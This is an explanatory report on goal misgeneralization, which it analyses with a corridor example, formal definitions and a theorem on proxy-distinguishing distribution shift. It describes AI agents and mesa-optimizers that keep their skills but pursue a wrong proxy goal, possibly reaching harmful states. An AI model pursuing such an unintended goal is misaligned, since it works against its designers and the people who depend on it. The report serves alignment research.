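# When formal models predict competent pursuit of a proxy goal rather than incoherent failure off-distribution

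## Two ways to fail in a new environment

A machine-learning system often performs worse in situations that differ from its training, and it can fail there in two ways. In an *incoherent failure*, or capability failure, the system loses its skills and gets stuck, wanders about, or does things that serve no goal well. In *competent proxy pursuit*, the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a *proxy goal*, one that required nearly the same behavior as the intended goal during training but requires different behavior elsewhere. Most papers on competent proxy pursuit call it *goal misgeneralization*.

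Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. We need only a few of its basic concepts to state the problem exactly.

### A corridor with a coin at the end

The standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the state (possibly with some randomness), and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

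The running example is a small MDP invented for this report. A corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, and one of them holds a coin. The state consists of the agent's cell and the coin's cell. The agent can step left or right, and stepping into the wall at either end leaves it in place. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The *return* of an episode is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. In the corridor each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the *discount*, so the return is

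r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.9² r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from the first step, r₂ from the second, and so on. An agent that needs k steps to reach the coin therefore earns 0.9^(k−1), which is 1 for a coin in the next cell and 0.81 for a coin three cells away. Starting positions vary and some policies act at random, so one compares policies by *expected* return, the average over what chance might bring. *Regret* is how far a policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable.

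The *training distribution* is the range of situations that training supplies, together with how often each occurs. In the corridor the agent starts anywhere except on the coin, with equal chances, and the coin is always in cell 10. Now take three policies:

- *Go to the coin*: step toward the coin, wherever it is.
- *Go right*: step right, always.
- *Right-or-random*: step right if the coin is in cell 10, and otherwise step left or right at random with equal chances.

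In training, all three walk straight to cell 10. Each earns about 0.65 on average over the ten starting cells, the most any policy can earn, so each has zero regret. More training of the same kind would not separate them, because they choose the same action in every state that training contains. Training contains ten of the 110 states in which the agent is not already on the coin.

### The coin moves

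A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations of training and those of later use, and a situation that training contained very rarely or never is *off-distribution*. Start the agent in cell 5, then, with the coin in cell 2. The floor still works as before: a step left is still a step left. Only the coin's position has changed, and the policy can respond to that position, since it is part of the state. (Had the floor turned slippery, the shift would have been in the rules by which actions change the state, and even an agent with exactly the intended goal might have performed badly.)

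*Go to the coin* takes three steps and earns a return of 0.9² = 0.81. *Go right* walks to cell 10 and then keeps pushing against the wall, so its return is 0.

*Right-or-random* takes a little algebra. Let q be the average discount that builds up while the agent gets one cell closer to the coin than it is now. The next step costs a factor of 0.9 whichever way it goes. Half the time that step brings the agent closer and the job is done. The other half it takes the agent one cell further off, which leaves two cells to make up, at an average discount of q². So

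q = 0.9 × (½ + ½ q²)

and the solution below 1 is q ≈ 0.627. The coin is three cells away, which makes the average discount for the whole trip q³ ≈ 0.246. That is one factor of 0.9 too many, because a reward on the very first step has no discount, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.274. The wall at cell 10 stops the agent from drifting off indefinitely and lifts the exact figure a little, to 0.275.

| Policy | Behavior, agent at 5 and coin at 2 | Return | Regret |
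|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Three steps left | 0.81 | 0 |
| Go right | Walks to cell 10 and stays there | 0 | 0.81 |
| Right-or-random | Wanders until it hits the coin | 0.28 | 0.53 |

*Right-or-random* now moves at random, yet it earns more of the intended reward than *go right*, which still crosses the corridor as efficiently as before. Someone who saw only the scores might well conclude that *go right* was the more broken of the two.

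A return of exactly 0 doesn't identify competent proxy pursuit either, since an agent that shuffles back and forth between cells 5 and 6 also earns 0 without pursuing any goal. The ranking also depends on where the coin is. If the coin is in cell 8 and the agent still starts in cell 5, *go right* picks it up on the way to the wall and earns 0.81, while the random walker, by symmetry, gets 0.28 again. A *distinguishing level* is an environment in which pursuing the proxy goal lowers the return under the intended goal. For *go right*, the level with the coin in cell 2 is distinguishing and the level with the coin in cell 8 is not, so its average test score depends on how many levels of each kind the tester included.

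The same trained agent can fail in either way, depending on what changes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, it shared its world with an expert bot that visited them correctly, and by copying the bot it usually got the order right on its first try. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, it followed the anti-expert past every obstacle and was penalized repeatedly, even though it could observe its past reward.

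Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1 in that world, while following the anti-expert earned a heavily negative total. The loss was this large partly because of the test's design, since a bot that is always wrong is the worst thing to copy. But the same trained agent showed both failures, and which one appeared depended on what the researchers changed.

The corridor as described doesn't determine which policy a real learner would end up with, because all three are perfect in training. A model that predicts one of them over the others needs a further assumption, perhaps about how the agent computes its actions or which of several equally good solutions the learning method tends to find. The question for each formal model is which assumptions make it predict *go right* rather than *right-or-random*.

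### Why the kind of failure matters

So far, the worst outcome for *go right* has been missing a coin. Suppose the reward function had always included a penalty of 1 for entering cell 10 when the coin is elsewhere, and that doing so ended the episode. This never happens in training, so all three policies still look perfect there. With the agent at 5 and the coin at 2, *go right* now takes the shortest path to the one harmful cell and earns −0.9⁴, or about −0.66. The random walker sometimes enters cell 10 too, but less often and usually later, so its average return is still positive, at about +0.17. With a penalty of 100, the two returns become roughly −66 and −10.

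*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) argues that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas a capability failure risks only accidents caused by incompetence. That seems right as far as it goes, but a proxy goal need not be harmful (*go right* did damage only because cell 10 happened to be a bad place to go), and accidents caused by incompetence can be very serious when the system is running something important.

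The two failures also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its world. Improving the model's predictions would probably make incoherent failure less common, but if the agent judges its plans by the wrong standard, better predictions may only help it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

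This bears on the broader claim that capabilities generalize further than goals. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that once AI systems start to perform really well far outside their training, their skills will carry over to new situations, but by default their *alignment*, the match between what they pursue and what their designers want, will not. If he is right, very capable systems will tend to fail the way *go right* does. Others disagree, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) presents both his argument and the opposite one, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities.

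### Where the distinction comes from

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished between *benign* and *malign* failures. In a benign failure, the system cannot handle a novel situation and performs poorly, perhaps erratically. In a malign failure, it still behaves competently but uses its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal. "Malign" does not imply malice. Christiano did not consider benign failures safe, because incompetence can be catastrophic when the stakes are high enough.

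He also admitted that the distinction between lost skill and a wrong goal is not always clear. For example, a system might predict a person's preferences and then search every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction looks like ordinary incompetence, but the search turns it into a goal that the system pursues with its full capability. So whether a mistake counts as lost skill or a wrong goal can depend on which part of the system makes it.

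In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when training produces a system that is itself an *optimizer*, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They called such a system a *mesa-optimizer* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. They called the criterion that training uses to select the system the *base objective*; in reinforcement learning this is generally the expected return. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective training found that produced good performance. If the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere, the system is *pseudo-aligned*, and in new situations "its capabilities might generalize while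 its objective does not."

Their example is similar to the corridor. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In those mazes, a reward for reaching anything red would be equivalent. The agent then enters mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It might reliably find the blue doors, or it might just as reliably find the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues mention the remaining possibility, that the agent fails to generalize at all, only in a footnote.

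That emphasis follows from what they assumed. A mesa-optimizer computes its actions from its mesa-objective, so they expected its behavior to keep serving that objective after a distribution shift, more robustly than it serves the base objective. In another footnote, Hubinger and colleagues said they were assuming that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and called it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. One candidate for the assumption that yields *go right* is therefore that the trained agent contains a search aimed at the proxy. The corridor gives some reason to doubt that search is necessary, because *go right* is a single action repeated forever and needs no search, yet from the outside it still looks like the behavior of an agent that wants to be at the right-hand wall.

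Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, compared the two failures in a short note, *2-D Robustness* (2019), and matched them to Christiano's benign and malign failures. Mikulik proposed splitting robustness, or how well a system keeps working off-distribution, into two quantities, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", where people usually treat it as one. More of a single quantity would always be better, but under this split, skills that survive a shift are good only insofar as the alignment survives too. Mikulik suggested that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. The corridor example supports this, at least when the coin is at 2.

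He granted that the older picture had the advantage of using a single quantity that is easy to measure, the difference between the system's performance on the base objective in training and off-distribution. He had no obvious way to measure his two axes, and anyone who claims that a particular agent is pursuing the wrong goal, and hasn't merely broken down, needs one.

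## How to tell pursuit of a wrong goal from random behavior

Any behavior maximizes some reward function, so finding one that fits an agent's behavior doesn't show that the agent is pursuing a proxy goal. Calling the behavior proxy pursuit is informative only if we limit which goals count, or if a goal explains the behavior better than some explanation without goals. Researchers have tried both, and their choices affect which failures count as competent proxy pursuit.

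### Every policy is optimal for some reward

If the reward is 0 at every step, all policies earn the same return, so the random walker in the corridor does as well as any other agent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls such a reward function *trivial*. One can also tailor a reward to a behavior. If the only rewards are 1 for stepping right out of cell 5 and 1 for stepping left out of cell 6, an agent that moves back and forth between these two cells forever earns the largest possible return. One can build such a reward for any fixed rule of action.

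*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to exclude goals tailored to fit the observed behavior, which are to bar goals from referring to the agent's own actions and to penalize complicated goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes the second approach, using reward functions that assign a reward to only some of the states. It also suggests counting policies that are nearly optimal, since real agents are never exactly optimal for any reward function worth considering.

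If the reward can depend only on which cell the agent is in, and not on its actions, then no goal that prefers one cell to another makes the random walker optimal. For random stepping to be optimal, left and right must be equally good in every cell. In cell 0, a step left runs into the wall and leaves the agent where it is, so cell 0 must be worth as much as cell 1. In cell 1, the two steps lead to cells 0 and 2, so those must also be worth the same. Continuing this way along the corridor, every cell must be worth the same, which happens only if the reward is the same everywhere.

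The shuffling agent is harder to rule out as pursuing a goal. If being in cell 5 gives a reward of 1, shuffling between cells 5 and 6 is optimal, because the agent can't stand still in the middle of the corridor and the best it can do is step out and come straight back. A penalty on complicated goals doesn't help, because this reward singles out one cell, just as the reward that explains *go right* singles out cell 10.

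Another option is to measure how well a goal predicts behavior. For a given reward function, MacDermott and colleagues model agents that pursue it with varying competence and are otherwise as random as possible. They then measure how much better the best of these models predicts the actual behavior than assuming all actions are equally likely. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and steps toward it 80% of the time. The best cheese-seeking model gives its steps an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 and a random one scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be random.

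A test that compares a goal only with chance can mistake an agent that moves back and forth forever for one pursuing a goal, because its behavior is far from random. To rule this out, the goal has to predict the agent's behavior better than a simple rule such as "reverse the last step".

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain the same system mechanically or as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and it compares the two explanations. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newtonian physics does. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, can play at a high level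 without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is still a far shorter description than the list of its weights.

In their formal version, a *device* is a rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does next. An *agent* is a goal together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for it. An observer doesn't know which device or which goal to consider, so the method averages over all the candidates. Write τ for a *trajectory*, the record of what the system observed and did. Then

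p_dev(τ) = Σ (weight of device d) × (probability of τ if the system follows d)

p_agt(τ) = Σ (weight of goal R) × (probability of τ if the system pursues R)

where the sums run over all devices and over all goals. These are the *device mixture* and the *agent mixture*. The weights are *prior* weights, which the observer fixes before seeing the behavior.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with four colored balloons. The agent mixture gave equal weight to four goals, one for each balloon. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and the type of cell in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the behavior's probability under each mixture. Lower values mean a better fit, and each extra unit makes the behavior about 2.7 times less probable.

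| Behavior | Device mixture | Agent mixture | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The slow walker still counts as an agent because the difficulty of reaching its balloon outweighed its detours. Running in circles is orderly, but a simple reaction explains it better than the goal of reaching a balloon.

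The method gives a 92% probability that the random walker is a device, but the device mixture fit only slightly less badly than the alternative. Both mixtures did worse than a forecaster who gave each of the four moves an equal chance, who would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.6. The "device" label therefore covers both orderly reflexes and plain noise, so a system that receives it is not necessarily behaving incoherently.

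### A definition built on the comparison

Langosco and colleagues used the two mixtures to define goal misgeneralization. A policy undergoes it if, in the off-distribution test environment, the test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The definition includes no threshold for "low". They call the goal that the policy appears to optimize its *behavioral objective*. To estimate how likely each goal is to be that objective, one can multiply the goal's prior weight by the probability it gives to the behavior, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

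Telling the two apart requires a model of how an agent with a given goal would behave. One popular model assumes that a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Another option is to train a real learner on the goal and observe its behavior, but Langosco and colleagues note that computing the resulting probabilities is intractable in practice.

They checked the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with four kinds of trajectory:

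- *In-distribution*: the goal is in its usual place, and the walker takes the shortest path to it from a random start.
- *Goal misgeneralization*: the goal has moved to a random place, but the walker still takes the shortest path to the old one.
- *Capability failure*: the goal is in its usual place, but the walker starts somewhere random and moves at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the path from the usual start to the goal, it follows that path.
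- *Robust*: the goal has moved, and the walker takes the shortest path to the new place.

The agent mixture gave equal weight to every accessible square as a possible goal, and also included the goal's actual position, which could vary. The simulated agents sometimes made mistakes, and the calculation averaged over all possible error rates. A device's only input was the type of cell it faced in the direction of its last move.

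| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column follows from the two before it. The method starts from even odds between agent and device, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D))

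where A and D are the two negative logarithms. For the misgeneralizing walker, A − D is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9. Since e^(−15.9) is about one in eight million, the probability is even closer to 1 than the table's four digits show. For the capability failure, A − D is 3 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e³), or 0.047. The published 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, which is consistent with the rounding of 72 and 69.

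The method separates the cases correctly, but the researchers scripted all four behaviors, so the check tests the definition rather than the behavior of a trained network. They also scripted only one kind of incompetence, random movement, which is probably the easiest to recognize. Predicting fifty random choices among four moves gives a score of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, almost exactly the device mixture's score. The method classified the capability failure as a device, as it did the random walker among the balloons, because assuming a goal did not help predict the behavior.

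The agent mixture doesn't distinguish the misgeneralizing walker from the robust one, since both head efficiently for a square on the grid. Only the test reward separates them, so the definition depends on testing the policy on levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behavior.

### How much depends on the list of goals

In the grid, spreading the prior weight equally over 400 squares lowers a goal's score by at most ln 400, or about 6 units, and the misgeneralizing walker's goal still won by 15.9 units. Reversing this result would require cutting that goal's prior weight by a further factor of eight million.

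The corridor gives a much closer result. The *go right* policy starts in cell 5, with the coin in cell 2, and runs for ten steps. It reaches cell 10 in five steps and spends the other five pushing against the wall. The possible goals are "be in cell k as much as possible" for each of the eleven cells, weighted equally. There are eight devices, one for each way of choosing left or right in three situations: a wall on the left, a wall on the right, or no wall in reach. These are also weighted equally. Agents and devices both do what their goal or rule prescribes 90% of the time.

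Only one goal in eleven, cell 10, fits what the agent did. Among the rules, those that step right in the open and also next to the right-hand wall fit, which is two out of eight. The goal and these rules explain the ten steps equally well, so the error rate cancels, and the other candidates contribute almost nothing. That leaves

P(agent | τ) = (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/4) = 4/15 ≈ 0.27

and *go right* counts as a device. By this calculation, it doesn't undergo goal misgeneralization at all.

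If the list of goals includes only the left end, the right end and the coin, the weight of the right end rises to 1/3, the probability of "agent" becomes 4/7, or 0.57, and the same ten steps count as goal misgeneralization. More observation on levels like this one couldn't distinguish "be in cell 10" from "always step right", because both prescribe the same step in every cell, so their relative probability depends only on their initial weights. In the grid, however, walking to one fixed square from any start requires turns that depend on the walker's position, and a device that sees only the cell in front of it can't easily produce them.

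The list of goals can also be too broad. Suppose it contains, for each of the eight rules, the goal of following that rule, and no other goals. The two mixtures are then identical, so the probability of "agent" is ½ for every trajectory, which is the triviality problem again. This problem is absent from the grid only because Langosco and colleagues allowed no goals except reaching a square.

Orseau and colleagues found the same sensitivity in one of their own trajectories, where the system headed for the magenta balloon, then turned to the green one. When they assumed that an agent keeps one goal throughout, the agent mixture scored 92.1 and the device mixture 64.5 (lower is better), so their test classified the system as a device. When they allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent mixture scored 30.3 and the test classified the system as an agent.

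They also discuss weighting devices by simplicity, and the result again depends on the details. If the weighting penalizes devices for the computing time they need but doesn't penalize agents for planning, everything may look like an agent. To correct this, they suggest penalizing the description of a goal twice as heavily.

The comparison is still useful, because when the behavior is complex and one simple goal explains all of it, most reasonable lists of candidates will give the same result. But an observer who reports that an agent pursues a proxy should also say which other goals and rules they considered.

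For large environments, Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable. In their experiments with trained networks they counted outcomes instead. CoinRun, for example, is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin, which in their training levels was always at the right-hand end. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end. They counted goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin and reached the end. They took the capability failures from the training environments and the goal misgeneralization from levels with the coin in a random place, so the two rates don't describe the same levels. (Other researchers have proposed a causal definition, or measured coherence from pairwise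 preferences or from how much a model's answers vary between attempts.)

### A definition that asks what the model could have done

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that applies to any learning system and not only to reinforcement learning. They start from two notions. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a short round of further training, gets it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things of the model in the test setting:

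- its capabilities include those it needs to achieve the intended goal;
- its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

They illustrate "capable" with an assistant that books flights. It scores each flight by cost, number of stops and whether any part of the trip is at night, using one weight for each feature. If "a little tuning" means changing the weights, the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight. It is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because that needs a feature it doesn't have. A traveler's past choices fit both her true weights and a quite different set, and an assistant that learns the wrong set books her the worst flight available. This is goal misgeneralization because the assistant could have booked the best flight with other weights.

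Shah and colleagues' definition differs from Langosco and colleagues' in its condition on capability. If the misgeneralizing walker's real goal now lies behind a gate on the grid that opens only after a long sequence of moves not seen in training, the walker goes efficiently to the old place and earns nothing. This satisfies Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the walker's test reward is low and modeling it as pursuing a goal explains its path much better than modeling it as a device. But teaching this walker to open the gate would take about as long as teaching a new one, so under Shah and colleagues' definition this is a capability failure.

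Which answer is better depends on the purpose. The gate hardly matters if the worry is what the system will do with the skills it has kept, because the walker still competently goes to the wrong place. It matters a great deal for working out whether the designers could fix the problem by redirecting the system.

The disagreement can also go the other way. With eleven goals on the list, *go right* was probably a device. But its behavior is consistent with the goal of reaching the right-hand end, so under Shah and colleagues' definition it misgeneralizes if a little tuning would send it to the coin.

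Shah and colleagues' definition has no prior over goals, so it needs another way to exclude trivial ones. For their examples, they require "some non-trivial task on which the model achieves a near-optimal score", and they leave what counts as non-trivial to judgment. They also call their account of capability provisional. In a world as small as the corridor, learning from scratch is so quick that it is hard to say what would count as a head start.

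### Three hard cases

In the experiment with the colored spheres, the agent with the upside-down view got stuck near the top of the map, which Shah and colleagues classify as a capability failure. But the agent did the task "get to the top and stay there" about as well as one could. We can rule this out as a goal only if we judge that the task is trivial or that the agent could no longer do the intended one.

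The comparison with devices gives a reason for the judgment, at least in a simple version of the case. Suppose a walker on the 20-by-20 grid goes straight up until it meets a wall and then keeps pushing. A device's rule must match the walker's move in two situations, with four possible moves in each, so one rule in sixteen fits. Only one of the 400 possible goals fits. Counting as in the corridor, the odds are 25 to 1 in favor of a device. If the walker had taken a winding path around several corners to the same spot, few simple rules would have fit, and the odds would probably have favored a goal.

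It also matters whether the agent ends up in the same wrong place every time. Langosco and colleagues' definition evaluates the agent mixture separately for each trajectory, so each trajectory can have its own best goal. A walker that took an efficient path to a different random square in every episode would meet the definition as easily as one that always returned to the same square, although it would not be pursuing a single proxy. Calculating the joint probability of all the trajectories under one shared goal would fix this.

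If the agent in the corridor has a third action, standing still, it might use it at every step. When it starts in cell 5, the goal "be in cell 5" fits its behavior perfectly, but that is only one of eleven goals, while a third of all device rules produce standing still in the open. The probability of "agent" is therefore 3/14, or 0.21. If the agent stands still wherever it starts, no single cell explains all its episodes, and the probability falls to almost nothing. But an agent that always starts in cell 5 gets the maximum score on the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, because standing still is the only optimal behavior for the goal of being there and is as far from random as possible. The result therefore depends on whether the rival explanation is chance or a simple rule. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, standing still is presumably too trivial to count, although it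 might be the whole task for a system whose job is to hold a position.

The CoinRun agent with a permeable wall raises a different problem. Langosco and colleagues trained it with an *actor-critic* method, in which the *critic* estimates future reward and the *actor* chooses actions, learning to reach states that the critic rates highly. In ordinary test levels, the agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. This fits both "move right" and "go to the end wall", since moving right always leads to the wall in those levels.

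To test whether the agent was seeking the end wall or just moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through it. Instead, it kept moving right through the wall in all 114 trials. Yet the critic's value estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. In a separate comparison of 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The designers had intended the agent to get the coin, but the critic assigned high value to the area near the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

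Both definitions depend only on behavior, so they attribute "move right" to the agent regardless of the critic. That seems correct when the actor chooses every move. If the agent had instead chosen its moves by looking ahead for the critic's highest value estimate, the same critic would presumably have kept it at the wall. Langosco and colleagues also conclude that a mismatch between actor and critic could produce goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every state.

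The wall test also shows that any description of a proxy is provisional. Before the test, "the wall" and "to the right" described the agent's goal equally well, and another change to the game might show that "to the right" also fits more than one goal. Shah and colleagues hold that goals are relative to a setting, so behavior doesn't reveal a single goal. Experiments can still show what an agent does not pursue. In their replication of the CoinRun experiment, the agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, so it probably collected coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that ignored it entirely would have, which suggests that the coin still had a slight influence.

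Hadshar (2023) argues in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that the published examples conclusively show only *behavioral* goal misgeneralization, because researchers can currently observe a system's behavior but not its inner workings. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote Shah and colleagues' paper, made a similar point in an interview for the review: "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something."

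Hadshar adds that in realistic settings, pursuit of a wrong goal may often look just like lost capability. For example, one system for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues list this as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, in which the system competently detects rulers. Hadshar says a system that relies on rulers will simply fail to predict malignancy. Both descriptions fit the same errors, and a hospital would have no reason to keep using the system in either case. Hadshar also allows that the distinction between behavioral and "actual" goal misgeneralization may not matter, because a sufficiently capable system that acts as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal workings.

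## What good training performance leaves undecided

The definitions in the previous section classify behavior already observed. A prediction has to start from training, and the minimal assumption is that the trained policy scored well there. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out how much follows from that assumption when an intended goal and a proxy goal call for the same behavior in almost every training episode.

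### Levels and two goals

The setting is a family of MDPs that share states and actions but differ in certain parameters, such as the positions of walls and objects. Each choice of parameters is a *level*. Training and deployment draw levels from different distributions, and the policy can see which level it is in. Rewards are scaled so that every return is between 0 and 1.

In the corridor, a level consists of a starting cell and a coin cell, which makes 110 levels. Under the proxy goal, "be at the right-hand end", every step that ends in cell 10 earns a reward of 0.1, so even an agent that stays there forever earns at most 1 in total.

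A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. Training on such a level can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy as well as possible. Every level with the coin in cell 10 is non-distinguishing. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a return under the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible.

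The words "at least one" matter because policies that are equally good at the proxy can differ in how well they achieve the intended goal. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, a mouse should find a piece of cheese, but the proxy goal rewards its first visit to the top-left corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, one optimal policy for the proxy goes to the corner and stays there, never reaching the cheese, while another goes to the corner and then fetches the cheese.

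This makes the formal notion broader than the informal one from the first section. Under the informal notion, the level with the agent in cell 5 and the coin in cell 8 was not distinguishing for *go right*, because that policy collects the coin on its way. But collecting the coin ends the episode, so the agent can't reach cell 10 and every policy earns 0 under the proxy goal. Every policy is therefore optimal for the proxy, including one that never touches the coin, and the formal definition counts the level as distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note the same effect in their mazes when walls cut the mouse off from the corner but not from the cheese.

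By this definition, all 100 levels with the coin outside cell 10 are distinguishing, and C can be 0.38. The best intended return is lowest, at 0.9⁹ or about 0.387, when the agent starts at one end and the coin is at the other. In all 100 levels, some proxy-optimal policy earns no intended return.

A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is a change in how often C-distinguishing levels occur. Their share rises from α in training to β in deployment, and the remaining levels are non-distinguishing. The interesting case has α close to 0 and β close to 1.

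### Theorem 1 and its proof

Training has finite time and rarely finds a perfect policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore suppose only that training returns some policy whose expected return is within a tolerance ε of the best achievable. Say that such a policy *passes training*. Their Theorem 1 is that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy

- passes training,
- is best for the proxy goal in deployment, and
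- falls more than βC short of the best intended return in deployment.

The proof builds the policy level by level. In every non-distinguishing level, the policy does whatever is best for the proxy. In every C-distinguishing level, it follows a policy that is best for the proxy but loses more than C under the intended goal; the definition guarantees that one exists. Because the policy can observe which level it is in, it can combine these behaviors, so it is best for the proxy in every level.

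To check that it passes training, call this policy π, and let π* be a policy that is best for the intended goal in every level. Write V for the expected return under the intended goal, with the subscripts "dist" and "non" for the average over the distinguishing and the non-distinguishing levels of training. Then

V_train(π) = α V_dist(π) + (1 − α) V_non(π)

In non-distinguishing levels, what is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so V_non(π) = V_non(π*). In distinguishing levels, π may earn nothing, but returns are never negative. That gives

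V_train(π) ≥ (1 − α) V_non(π*) = V_train(π*) − α V_dist(π*) ≥ V_train(π*) − α

where the last step uses the fact that no return exceeds 1. The policy loses at most α in training, and α is at most ε, so it passes.

The same split applies in deployment, with β in place of α. The policy again loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and more than C in each distinguishing level, so its total loss is more than βC.

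The original corridor is the special case α = 0. There the theorem holds even for perfect training (ε = 0), because no training episode penalizes an agent for ignoring the coin.

### Random behavior passes the same test

The bound on the training loss doesn't depend on what the policy does in the distinguishing levels, because the proof uses only the fact that returns there lie between 0 and 1. The bound therefore still holds if proxy pursuit in those levels is replaced with any other behavior, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not take this step. For example, the same inequalities show that a policy that does what is best in the non-distinguishing levels and chooses every action at random in the distinguishing ones loses at most α in training, so it also passes if α ≤ ε.

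A policy that acts randomly in the distinguishing levels and optimally elsewhere has a deployment loss of β times the average regret of random behavior in the distinguishing levels. The theorem's guarantee of a loss greater than βC doesn't automatically apply to this policy, since random actions could do quite well under the intended goal in some levels. In a large maze with one piece of cheese, random actions will usually do badly, and when they do, both this policy and the one that pursues the proxy will pass training and fail in deployment.

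So Theorem 1 shows that competent proxy pursuit is compatible with good training performance, and the parallel argument shows the same for incoherent failure. Neither result makes one failure likelier than the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say as much about their own half: they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization "rather than modeling inductive bias", that is, whatever makes a learning method prefer one of the passing policies. (They also trained agents in mazes, and those experiments bear on the preference itself, as does the tendency of learning methods to prefer simple solutions. A later section takes up both.)

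Even the theorem's policy may look incompetent in some levels. When the agent can't reach the proxy goal, as when the agent is in cell 5 and the coin is in cell 8, every behavior is equally good for the proxy, so being "best for the proxy in deployment" doesn't constrain what the agent does there.

### One episode in a hundred

Suppose 1% of the corridor's training episodes put the coin in a random cell from 0 to 9 and start the agent in any other cell, while the other 99% keep the coin in cell 10. Then α = 0.01. Suppose also that the coin is never in cell 10 in deployment, so β = 1, and that the 100 levels with the coin in cells 0 to 9 are equally likely.

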